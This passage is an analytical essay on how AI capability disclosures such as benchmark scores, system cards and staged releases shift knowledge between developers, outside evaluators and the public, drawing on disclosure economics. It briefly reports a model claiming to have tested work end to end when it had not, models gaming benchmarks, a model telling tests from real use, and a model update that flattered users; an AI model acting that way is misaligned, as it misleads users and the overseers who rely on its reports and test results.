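# How publishing AI capability results changes what developers, outside evaluators and other readers know

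## What developers, evaluators and other readers know about an AI model

Capability disclosure means that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) publishes what one of its models can do. These models are general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers disclose capabilities in three main ways. They publish scores on standard tests called benchmarks. They issue system cards, documents that describe a model's tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. They also stage releases, giving a model to chosen groups before or instead of the general public.

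Legislators, customers and investors have few sources of information about an AI model other than its developer. The Indian news site ETV Bharat noted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from AI companies. But readers rarely all learn the same amount from a disclosure. An engineer at a competing company may work out from a system card which line of research is producing results, while a legislator reading the same document may learn only that a score went up.

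### Four parties

The developer is the organization that trained the model. A rival developer builds competing models with its own computers and researchers. An outside evaluator is independent of the developer and tests models or checks the developer's claims. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute and the Californian nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Most users, journalists and legislators are general readers, who see only what developers and others publish and cannot run serious tests.

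| | Developer | Rival developer | Outside evaluator | General reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows what it used | Published summary, plus experience with its own data | Usually the published summary | Published summary |
| Internal test results | All of them | Published ones | Published ones; more by agreement | Published ones |
| Elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing effort that draw out a model's best performance) | Chose the settings | Published settings, plus its own know-how | Published settings, plus its own know-how | Published settings, if any |
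| Unreleased models | Uses them | Knows only its own | Sometimes, by agreement | None |
| Own test runs | Any version | Public version | Public version; sometimes others | Casual use |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues also write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this stays undisclosed. Anthropic's disclosures about training data are an example. In June 2026 the company released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the make-up of the training data in one general sentence, as a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.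 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card for the November successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found that the training summary had not meaningfully changed.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about their training data, such as protecting trade secrets and security, though Bengio and colleagues add that withholding it can also hide the use of copyrighted material. The omission also matters for safety. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, so an outsider who does not know what the developer filtered lacks relevant evidence. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to find out, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

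Unreleased models are probably the larger gap in what outsiders know. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in 2026 and described three internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who looked only at public models could defend the claim that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. That claim no longer holds when the internal models are included, and the estimated rate of progress rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

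Outside evaluators know less than developers but more than other readers, and how much they know depends on what the developer lets them do. Anyone who can afford it can test a public model, but testing is fairly expensive. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, lists an average cost of $26.54 and a running time of 44 minutes for each task in its main index. Testers may also get responses from a different model than the one they meant to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it passed requests flagged by its safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The article charts a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

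The alternative is embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access to non-public information. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

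### What developers do not know

Other people know some things about an AI model that its developer does not. In *Information Flow* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes a chain from developers to deployers, the businesses that use a model, and on to the people it affects. Information goes missing in both directions. An employer that screens job applicants with an AI system may not know whether the training data resembles its applicant pool. The developer may know little about where customers use its system, and may therefore make inaccurate claims about it or fail to mention limitations. NTIA gives the example of an image generator, whose developer, to limit deepfakes, would need to hear about later adaptations and harm already done.

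Developers monitor their own products. Anthropic has a tool called Clio that extracts aggregate statistics from conversations. For the June card, the company ran it on 40,000 conversations per model in each of two products to see how often the model's tone was positive or negative. To protect users' privacy, Clio hides any cluster of conversations below a minimum size, and conversations in which the model's tone was strongly negative were too rare to meet that minimum. The same rule would hide any rare but harmful use. A hospital or bank that has deployed the model may also know more about its failures there than Anthropic does.

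Some facts about a model are unknown to everyone, including its developer. Bengio and colleagues stress that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and that tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities. Readers would therefore remain uncertain about the model even if its developer published every file it had.

### Three channels

NTIA distinguishes information that companies push out from information that others pull from a system by using it. Companies push out benchmark results and system cards. Staged release lets some people use the system and pull information from it themselves.

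A benchmark result is good only for ranking models on the same test. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 put it first among leading models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks, "even at medium effort". The system card adds that on the benchmark's Diamond subset, Fable 5 produced an acceptable solution in 30.2% of cases, against 14.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The launch post was accurate, but a reader who saw nothing else would not guess that Fable 5 failed more than two-thirds of the time on that subset. Even the full figures are a weak guide to how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

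System cards can include information that cannot be expressed as a number. Anthropic's June card, which is over 300 pages long, describes an episode in which Claude said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. However, cards have no common format. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA compared several and found large differences in depth. Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model by source (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from the code site GitHub), but described the data of LLaMA 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4. BigScience, a research project, documented the training data of its BLOOMZ model in detail. When such a document leaves something out, a reader cannot tell whether the developer is hiding it or does not know it.

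In a staged release, early testers can learn things about a model that other readers don't. The payments company Stripe, an early tester of Fable 5, reported that the model had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe's engineers presumably know which parts went badly, but Anthropic's launch post gave everyone else only two sentences about the work. The stages can be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months passed between Anthropic restricting its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations and the public release of Fable 5. Differences in access can also be permanent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the current version of Fable is available to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity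 or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

### One benchmark score, taken apart

Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of 89 programming tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The headline score in Anthropic's June card is 88.0%. Readers need several more facts to interpret this score, all of which are in the card.

Mythos 5, which most people cannot use, scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the public version, scored 84.3% because safeguards were triggered in 20.9% of its trials and Opus 4.8 completed those tasks. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%, so ordinary customers gained 1.6 points over the older model, compared with 5.3 points for Mythos 5 users.

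The 88.0% score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the computer. Anthropic had just switched to a new harness because the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts at one of the higher settings for effort, which is how much computing the model may use before it answers. Comparing 88.0% with a figure from an earlier card therefore means comparing harnesses as well as models. Anthropic ran this test at "high" effort, while the card's default for Mythos 5 is the maximum. It made five attempts at each task, 445 trials in all, and averaged the results. If it had counted a task as solved when any of the five attempts worked, the score would have been the same or higher.

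The comparison with GPT-5.5 is even less reliable. In the card's summary table, Fable 5 leads by 0.9 points, but GPT-5.5's score of 83.4% comes from OpenAI's harness. On Anthropic's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 83% when Anthropic ran it and 81% when the benchmark's maintainer ran it at the same effort setting. That difference is larger than Fable 5's lead in the table, and chance alone could explain it, since a rough binomial calculation for 445 trials at 84% gives a standard error of 1.7 points.

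Giving models access to tools can reverse their ranking on a benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools, compared with 56.8% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. With tools, Mythos Preview scored slightly higher, at 64.7% to 64.5%.

Finally, the model may have seen the answers in training. Anthropic screens for memorised solutions on SWE-bench, another set of programming tests, but readers have to look up the method in an earlier model's system card. The Terminal-Bench entry describes no such check. Tests of good behaviour have a subtler version of this problem. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught a model to game the benchmark.

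*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The 96.5% figure may somewhat overstate the problem, because the collection draws on leaderboards and standard data formats and could miss a setting that a developer stated only in a long document, where a general reader would miss it too.

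Their remedy is to trace each score to its source. For the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they record the benchmark family (MATH), who reported the score (Artificial Analysis), the version (500 questions), the subject (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). They also built two displays of this record. Researchers see which settings are missing, while policymakers see a plain statement that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

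### The information gap

An information gap is the difference between two parties' remaining uncertainty about the same fact. Remaining uncertainty, in turn, is the expected squared error of a party's best estimate after it has used all it knows. Let θ be the fact, say the percentage of month-long programming jobs that a new model can finish, and let Iᵢ be everything party i knows. Its best estimate is the average value of θ given that knowledge, E[θ | Iᵢ], and its remaining uncertainty is

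Uᵢ = E[(θ − E[θ | Iᵢ])²].

The gap between party i and a less informed party j is Uⱼ − Uᵢ. Each fact has its own gap, so a developer can know more than another party about its model's test results but less about how a hospital uses the model.

A single disclosure can narrow the knowledge gap between the developer and outsiders while widening the gap among outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer's estimate of a model's capability is typically off by 2 points, an evaluator's by 8 and a general reader's by 10. The developer then publishes a technical system card. The evaluator learns a lot from it and is now typically off by 5, while the general reader learns a little and is off by 9.

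| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's remaining uncertainty | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluator's remaining uncertainty | 64 | 25 |
| General reader's remaining uncertainty | 100 | 81 |
| Gap between developer and evaluator | 60 | 21 |
| Gap between developer and general reader | 96 | 77 |
| Gap between evaluator and general reader | 36 | 56 |

Both outsiders know more than before and both have gained on the developer, yet the distance between them has grown by more than half.

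Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a similar case. The public version said that AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Until METR published that judgement in November, private access had added to the evaluator's knowledge but not to the public's.

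Publication gave other readers part of what Anthropic and METR knew. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details would show others how to go faster.

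People who disagree about capability disclosure mostly disagree about which of these gaps it changes, and there are five common views. The most hopeful is that publishing results narrows the gap between developers and outsiders, because outsiders learn what the developer already knew. Others think skilled readers gain most, because only they have the time and training to draw correct conclusions from a system card. A third view is that developers keep their lead whatever they publish, because they choose what to leave out. A fourth is that rival developers benefit most, because they can act on technical details that mean nothing to anyone else. Finally, some want developers to inform selected organisations first, so that those responsible for defending against a new capability learn of it before people who might abuse it.

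## The view that publishing results narrows the gap

On this view, developers have good reason to publish what they know, and publishing helps outsiders catch up. Economists worked out the argument for why sellers of ordinary goods would disclose what they know in the early 1980s. Applying it to AI developers is an analogy, but they are in much the same position as those sellers, because they know how good their product is and buyers don't.

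### Unravelling

Suppose ten developers each have one new model. The models' test scores run from 1 to 10, with one model at each score. Any developer may stay silent, but anyone can check a published score, so a false one would be caught. Customers pay more for a model with a higher score.

Suppose all ten developers are silent at first. Customers can't tell the models apart, so they value each one at the average, 5.5. The five developers with scores of 6 or more could get a better price by publishing, so they do. Customers can now infer that the silent developers have scores between 1 and 5, and they value those models at 3. The developers with 4 and 5 can now get a better price by publishing, so they do too. The average among the silent developers drops to 2 and the developer with 3 publishes, then it drops to 1.5 and the developer with 2 publishes. The developer with 1 can publish or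 not, since customers already know its score.

| Scores of silent developers | Value of silence | Who publishes next | Customers' remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 | 8.25 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody needs to | 0 |

The last column is an average over all ten developers. Each developer knows its own score exactly, so this average is also the information gap between developer and customer. The gap shrinks by almost 90% when the top five developers publish their scores.

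Economists call this process unravelling, a term that *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces to a 1978 paper by Viscusi. The process doesn't have to happen in rounds, because a developer that can foresee the outcome has no reason to wait to publish.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) extended the argument to statements that are true but vague. A seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted the apples in each box. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with the label, so a vague label gains the seller nothing.

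Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research was of this type. One of Grossman's buyers would have guessed that the true speedup was just below 2, since a company with a speedup of 1.3 would have wanted to say so. Anthropic's private estimate was indeed just below 2, so a suspicious reader would have come closer to the truth than a trusting one. This is only one case, though, and a company can have other reasons for naming a round number.

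Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each of them, but can't falsify any. A seller can always disclose everything, so no seller has to accept a valuation below the true one. But rational buyers' valuations must be right on average across all sellers. If buyers undervalue nobody, they therefore can't overvalue anybody either, so every valuation is exact. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as one of "extreme skepticism".

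This argument does not require competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist whose customers each buy from it only once, which should make them as easy as possible to mislead. A developer with a model far ahead of all others would therefore still have to publish. Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free, a law requiring it does not make buyers better informed, but he told readers to treat this conclusion with extreme caution because disclosure often has a cost.

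### The conditions

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and call several of them strong. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives a shorter list for senders who can reveal information credibly: disclosure is free, readers know that the sender is informed, and they are sceptical if the sender stays silent. For AI test results, the conditions are that the result is verifiable and free to publish, that everyone knows the developer has it, and that readers understand it and distrust a developer that stays silent.

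A diamond's weight is verifiable in Grossman's sense, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not, because nobody has settled what "best" means. A benchmark score for a public model is closer to the diamond's weight because outsiders can repeat the test, at least if the developer has published the settings. The results that Reuel and colleagues collected suggest that few developers do. A score for an unreleased model is closer to the doctor's claim because outsiders without access can't test it.

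When buyers can't check a product's quality, Grossman's solution is a warranty. Buyers may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but everyone can see when it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. Rational buyers then distrust any seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could likewise promise to pay for failed tasks. Customers would be better protected but wouldn't learn more about quality, because good and bad sellers in Grossman's model all end up offering the same full warranty. Legislators would gain nothing, because they want to know what an AI model can do rather than to be compensated when it fails.

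Disclosure may not have to be free, as Grossman thought it did. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure is still possible when disclosure is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the seller discloses, although an outcome in which some sellers stay silent is usually possible too. For a developer, the main cost of publishing a report is probably what its rivals learn from it, rather than the money spent on it.

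Readers must also know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom points out that his model assumes an extreme version of this, in which the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside a developer can verify that. If a company says nothing about a test, it may have a bad result or may never have run the test, and a reader who can't tell which has less reason to assume the worst.

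Published results can still be hard to understand. In Grossman's example, a doctor could explain his research on ulcers to a patient only by first teaching the patient four years of medicine. Milgrom has a version of the sales model in which the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's results. Suppose a developer has ten comparable scores and readers can absorb three. The developer publishes its best three, perhaps 9, 8 and 8, and sceptical readers assume that none of the other seven is above 8. They are right, but they still don't know whether those seven are mostly 7s or mostly 2s. Publishing more would not help readers who can absorb only three scores. Grossman warned that broad disclosure laws lead sellers who fear lawsuits to publish so much that buyers struggle to interpret it and good sellers no longer stand out. A very long system card could have the same effect.

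Readers also have to know what to ask. Grossman observes that a house can have so many possible defects that a buyer doesn't know which to ask about. Similarly, a legislator who has never heard of a harness won't notice when a developer doesn't name the one it used.

Finally, even a reader who distrusts silence needs to know which way the developer would want to mislead. In Dranove and Jin's list, quality has a single dimension and every buyer wants more of it. Skill at breaking into computer systems doesn't fit that description, because some customers will pay for it while a government may want to restrict a model that has too much of it. A developer that publishes no hacking score could be hiding a weak model from customers or a dangerous one from regulators, and a reader who assumes the worst still can't tell which. Unravelling probably works best for results that every audience reads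 the same way, such as the rate at which a model makes up facts.

### What one public result does to the gaps

Unravelling explains why a developer might publish. How much outsiders then learn depends on the accuracy of the published result and what they already knew. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of models from accounting research, represents a disclosure as the true value plus random noise. The same set-up gives a simple baseline for AI.

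Let a model's true capability be a number that outsiders can initially guess only roughly, with a variance of 100. An evaluator runs a private test whose noise has a variance of 25. If everything follows a normal distribution, precision (one divided by the variance) adds up across independent sources, so the evaluator's remaining uncertainty is

1 / (1/100 + 1/25) = 20.

The general reader has no test and stays at 100, so the gap between the two is 80. Now the developer publishes a result whose noise also has a variance of 25, and both outsiders understand it equally well. The general reader moves to 20, where the evaluator was before. The evaluator combines the public result with the private one and moves to

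1 / (1/100 + 1/25 + 1/25) = 11.1.

The gap falls from 80 to 8.9. In the table, the developer's own remaining uncertainty is 4 throughout, an invented figure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's remaining uncertainty | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluator's remaining uncertainty | 20 | 11.1 |
| General reader's remaining uncertainty | 100 | 20 |
| Gap between developer and evaluator | 16 | 7.1 |
| Gap between developer and general reader | 96 | 16 |
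| Gap between evaluator and general reader | 80 | 8.9 |

Every gap shrinks, and the party that knew least gains most. This does not depend on the particular numbers. Write a for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, b for that of the evaluator's private test and p for that of the public result. The gap between evaluator and general reader is

1/(a + p) − 1/(a + b + p) = b / [(a + p)(a + b + p)],

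which always falls as p rises. Even a poor public result, with a noise variance of 400, would cut the gap from 80 to 61. The reason is diminishing returns: a second measurement adds less than a first, and for the general reader the public result is the first.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent. If the developer and the evaluator both used a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data, both results would be too high for the same reason, and the evaluator would learn less from having two of them. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the evaluator and the general reader understand the results equally well. If they don't, the gap between them can widen.

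### Paying once for the same knowledge

Publication can also save outsiders money. In *Optimal Release of Information by Firms* (1985), Douglas Diamond modelled investors who can each pay to research a company. Without disclosure, many of them pay to learn much the same thing. If the company adopts a policy of releasing the information, it bears the cost once and investors no longer have to duplicate the work. Their beliefs also become more similar, which in Diamond's model lets them share risk better and benefits shareholders as a whole.

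As an invented example, suppose 200 organisations each want to know how well an AI model writes software, and a decent test costs $50,000. Testing separately would cost them $10 million in total. The developer has already run the test and might spend $100,000 writing it up properly.

With the baseline numbers, a private test lowers an outsider's remaining uncertainty from 100 to 20 before publication, but only from 20 to 11.1 afterwards. Because the improvement falls from 80 to 8.9, many organisations that would have paid for a test before publication won't pay for one afterwards. If none of them test, they all end up at 20 and the gap between them disappears.

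If everyone relies on a developer's published result instead of running their own tests, nobody will catch an error in it, and the result becomes harder to trust. Publication is therefore more useful if a few evaluators keep testing, even when the benefit to them no longer justifies the effort.

Grossman and Milgrom consider a company that has seen its result and is deciding whether to reveal it, which Verrecchia calls a question of discretion. Diamond instead asks which disclosure arrangement people would prefer before anyone knows the result, which Verrecchia calls a question of efficiency. A developer that promises in advance to publish its scores, whatever they are, doesn't need sceptical customers to push it into disclosure, though it does have to keep the promise when the scores are bad.

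### Christiano's case for shared understanding

Informing outsiders is of little use if nobody acts on what they know. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people would act, and that sharing information about what language models can and can't do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI. He then ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. Besides scores, he wanted to make public the test tasks, the results of particular agents (models set up to carry out multi-step tasks), and accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He even included small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

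On this view, a developer that underestimates its own model will take too few precautions. How much security a laboratory needs, for example, depends largely on how much harm a thief could do with the model. Even a careful developer can underestimate its model, for instance by assuming that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Christiano expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that prompts governments to act, unless a serious incident does so first. Clear evidence would also make reckless policies harder to defend in public.

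Christiano expected published results to narrow the information gap by teaching outsiders more than insiders, because people who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them. This is the same reasoning as in the baseline calculation, and Christiano offered no measurements of who had learned what. The claim is plausible for a finding that anyone can follow, such as how long a programming job a model can complete. It is less plausible for a page of benchmark settings, which may mean a lot to an engineer and nothing to a minister's adviser.

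The sizes of these effects are also guesses. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He estimated the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI development, but called that ratio a wild guess. He argued separately that agents built from steps people can read are a fairly safe form of AI, so faster progress on them might do little harm. A reader can reject that argument and still accept the case for publishing results.

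Christiano also expected the benefit to be greatest over the following few years, while the world could still be taken by surprise, because dangerous capabilities would later become obvious. By late 2026, this reasoning weakens the case for publishing results about public models, since hundreds of millions of people can see for themselves what those models can do, but strengthens it for unreleased models, where surprises are still possible.

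### Calls for prompt disclosure

If unravelling worked perfectly, developers would publish without being asked. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) collected the views of people who were asking them to. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Defenders replied that the companies hadn't promised to release each report at the same time as the model.

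During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any safety tests. Grossman's buyers would have assumed the worst, but that inference works only if they know a result exists. The missing card for GPT-4.1 creates the same problem, since outsiders cannot tell the most capable developer from the most careless one when neither publishes anything.

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted companies to disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, to give the public more time to prepare. Early disclosure matters most for threats such as biological weapons, where biosecurity experts and officials need time to build defences. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two writers on AI policy who disagree about much else, argued that deliberate regulation is impossible if even many experts have no idea what companies are building.

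Transformer found three recurring requests: that companies publish enough concrete results for outside experts to judge their safety claims, that they describe the risks they expect over the coming months and years and their plans for limiting them, and that they protect employees who report violations. Outside audits could substitute for whistleblower protection. Wildeford complained that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Milgrom had to assume some way of finding out that a company is holding something back, and audits and whistleblowers provide one.

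The article is advocacy and mostly quotes people who share its position. It shows that disclosure in 2025 was late and patchy, which is good evidence against complete unravelling. It also claims, more speculatively, that outside experts would have caught problems the companies missed, such as an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Which conditions each argument needs

| | Verifiable result | Free to publish | Readers know a result exists | Readers understand it | Readers distrust silence |
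|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling | Yes | Yes, or nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline calculation | Yes, and readers know how noisy it is | No | No | Yes, all equally | No |
| Diamond | Yes | No, only cheaper than separate tests | No, if the developer commits in advance | Yes | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No, if the benefits exceed the costs | No | Developers and policymakers must | No |
| Calls for prompt disclosure | Yes, with audits to help | No | No, since a duty to report would tell them | Outside experts must | No |

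Only the unravelling argument depends on readers distrusting developers who don't publish a result. If customers and legislators ignore a missing result, developers have less reason to publish voluntarily, but the other arguments are still reasons to require them to publish.

These arguments all depend on somebody understanding the results, which cannot be guaranteed by publishing them promptly or by making publication a legal duty. Transformer cites an independent analysis of the biology tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst praised the company for sharing the tests, but could not tell from the multiple-choice scores whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

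## The view that skilled readers gain most from publication

Some people think that when a developer publishes one document for everybody, the readers who were already good at interpreting such documents usually learn the most from it. For example, the analyst who went through OpenAI's biology tests could at least tell that the scores were inconclusive, while a reader without that training would have seen a list of percentages. The baseline calculation excluded this possibility by assuming that an evaluator and a general reader understand a result equally well.

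Most of the theory behind this view is about investors reading company accounts. Unlike most readers of system cards, investors often profit at each other's expense, so the analogy with AI is loose in that respect.

### Turning an announcement into private knowledge

In *Market Liquidity and Volume around Earnings Announcements* (1994), the accounting researchers Oliver Kim and Robert Verrecchia argued that the gap in knowledge between skilled and unskilled traders can be larger just after an earnings announcement than in a quiet month. The announcement gives everyone figures that only a few people knew before, but skilled traders are better at working out what those figures imply. Their conclusions are new private knowledge, which they could not have had before the company published.

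Kim and Verrecchia therefore predicted that dealers, who quote prices to anyone who asks, will widen the margin between their buying and selling prices, because they will worry that the next customer has just worked out something they haven't. They also predicted that trading volume may rise despite the wider margin, because skilled traders now have opinions to act on. Trading data are mixed. Furfine, in *Earnings announcements, private information, and liquidity*, found that trades in ten large companies moved prices less just after earnings news, by at most a third, which suggests that private knowledge still mattered, but less than before.

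An evaluator can interpret a benchmark score in much the same way. Suppose an evaluator has learned from earlier tests that a certain harness adds about three points to a model's score. The evaluator can use this knowledge to judge a new model only after the developer publishes a score and names the harness. The evaluator can then subtract about three points, while a general reader takes the score as it stands.

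### The baseline calculation with unequal skill

Take the baseline again, in which the evaluator has a private test and the general reader has none. Suppose the evaluator still reads the published result with a noise variance of 25, but the general reader misunderstands so much of it that the noise variance is effectively 400. The general reader's remaining uncertainty after publication is

1 / (1/100 + 1/400) = 80,

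instead of 20. The evaluator ends up at 11.1, as before. The table adds a middle stage, in which the evaluator has read the result and the general reader hasn't got to it yet.

| | Before publication | Only the evaluator has read it | Both have read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's remaining uncertainty | 20 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| General reader's remaining uncertainty | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Difference | 80 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
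| Ratio | 5 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Difference in typical error, in points | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

The gap is largest in the middle stage on every measure, as Kim and Verrecchia would expect. Once both parties have read the result, whether publication has narrowed or widened the gap depends on the measure. The difference in remaining uncertainty has fallen from 80 to 68.9, but the ratio has risen from 5 to 7.2. The last row shows each party's typical error in points on the test, which is the square root of its remaining uncertainty, and the difference in typical error has barely changed.

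With these starting points, the ratio rises whenever the general reader's noise variance is above 125, but the difference rises only when it is above about 1,025. Between those values, publication widens the gap as a ratio but narrows it as a difference, so either description is correct.

Which measure to use depends on what the knowledge is for. A legislator deciding whether to regulate a model isn't competing with an evaluator, so the relevant change is the fall in the legislator's own uncertainty from 100 to 80. If the harm from a wrong belief grows with the square of the error, the difference between the two readers' uncertainty is a sensible measure because it shows how much more harm the general reader's errors do. The ratio is more relevant when two parties negotiate or compete and the better informed one can exploit the other.

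How much the evaluator knew beforehand also matters. If the evaluator had no private test, both parties would start at 100. After publication the evaluator would be at 20 and the general reader at 80, so the gap would grow from 0 to 60, and it would also grow on every other measure. This is roughly what happens with a model that no outsider has been able to test. The first published results leave outsiders better informed overall, but less equally so. An evaluator who has already tested a public model has less to learn from the developer's score, so the general reader has a better chance of catching up.

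### Buyers who watch other buyers

Skilled readers can also change the behaviour of people who understand a disclosure poorly. Di Maggio and Pagano (2014), in *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency with Costly Information Processing*, model the sale of an asset, such as a bundle of loans, to two kinds of buyer. "Speculators" understand the disclosed data without effort and trade only to profit from that skill. "Hedgers" have to work to understand the data and want the asset for another reason, as a farmer might want insurance against a fall in crop prices.

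A hedger chooses a level of attention, a, between 0 and 1, and then reads the data correctly with probability (1 + a)/2. With no attention, the hedger is right half the time. Attention costs the hedger θa²/2, where θ measures how hard the hedger finds the work. The best level of attention is proportional to the difference in value between a good asset and a bad one, and inversely proportional to θ. So if a document becomes twice as hard to understand, a hedger who would have chosen 0.5 and been right 75% of the time chooses 0.25 and is right 62.5% of the time.

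Hedgers in this model know that they are less skilled than speculators, so they are afraid to buy what speculators have turned down. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect on the seller. The asset is worth either 100 or 40, with equal probability. If the seller discloses nothing, speculators can't use their skill, and hedgers compete to buy the asset for its average value of 70.

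Now the seller discloses the data, and a speculator is the first to look at it. The speculator buys only if the asset is worth 100. If it is still for sale afterwards, hedgers conclude that it is worth 40 and won't pay more. So a seller with a good asset who rejects the speculator's offer can get only 40 from a hedger. If the seller and speculator have equal bargaining power, they settle halfway between 40 and 100, at 70. The seller gets 70 for a good asset and 40 for a bad one, an average of 55. Disclosure has cost the seller an average of 15, which goes to the speculator.

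In Di Maggio and Pagano's model, disclosure can also benefit sellers. It saves hedgers from expensive mistakes, so a hedger who is first to see an asset and reads good news about it will pay more. Sellers have to weigh this benefit against the drawbacks of disclosure. They will be more willing to disclose if buyers can't see each other's trades, because hedgers then have less chance to notice that a speculator has declined to buy.

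In this model, hedgers also do worse when the seller discloses nothing, because they make more mistakes with less information. A disclosure can therefore help skilled readers most and still help unskilled readers. In an extension of the model, speculators can pay to research the asset themselves if the seller discloses nothing. Only the hedgers are then uninformed, which makes them less eager to buy and gives the seller more reason to disclose. A public AI model is closer to this case, because evaluators can test it whatever the developer publishes.

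The worry that less skilled buyers are left with what skilled buyers have rejected applies less well to AI, because many customers can use the same model. A hospital can subscribe to Claude even if a software company already has, so Claude's availability doesn't suggest that skilled customers have rejected it. To conclude that they had, the hospital would need to hear that specialists had read the system card and switched to something else. Following them would then probably be sensible, since Di Maggio and Pagano's hedgers always benefit from seeing what speculators do.

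### When too few people understand

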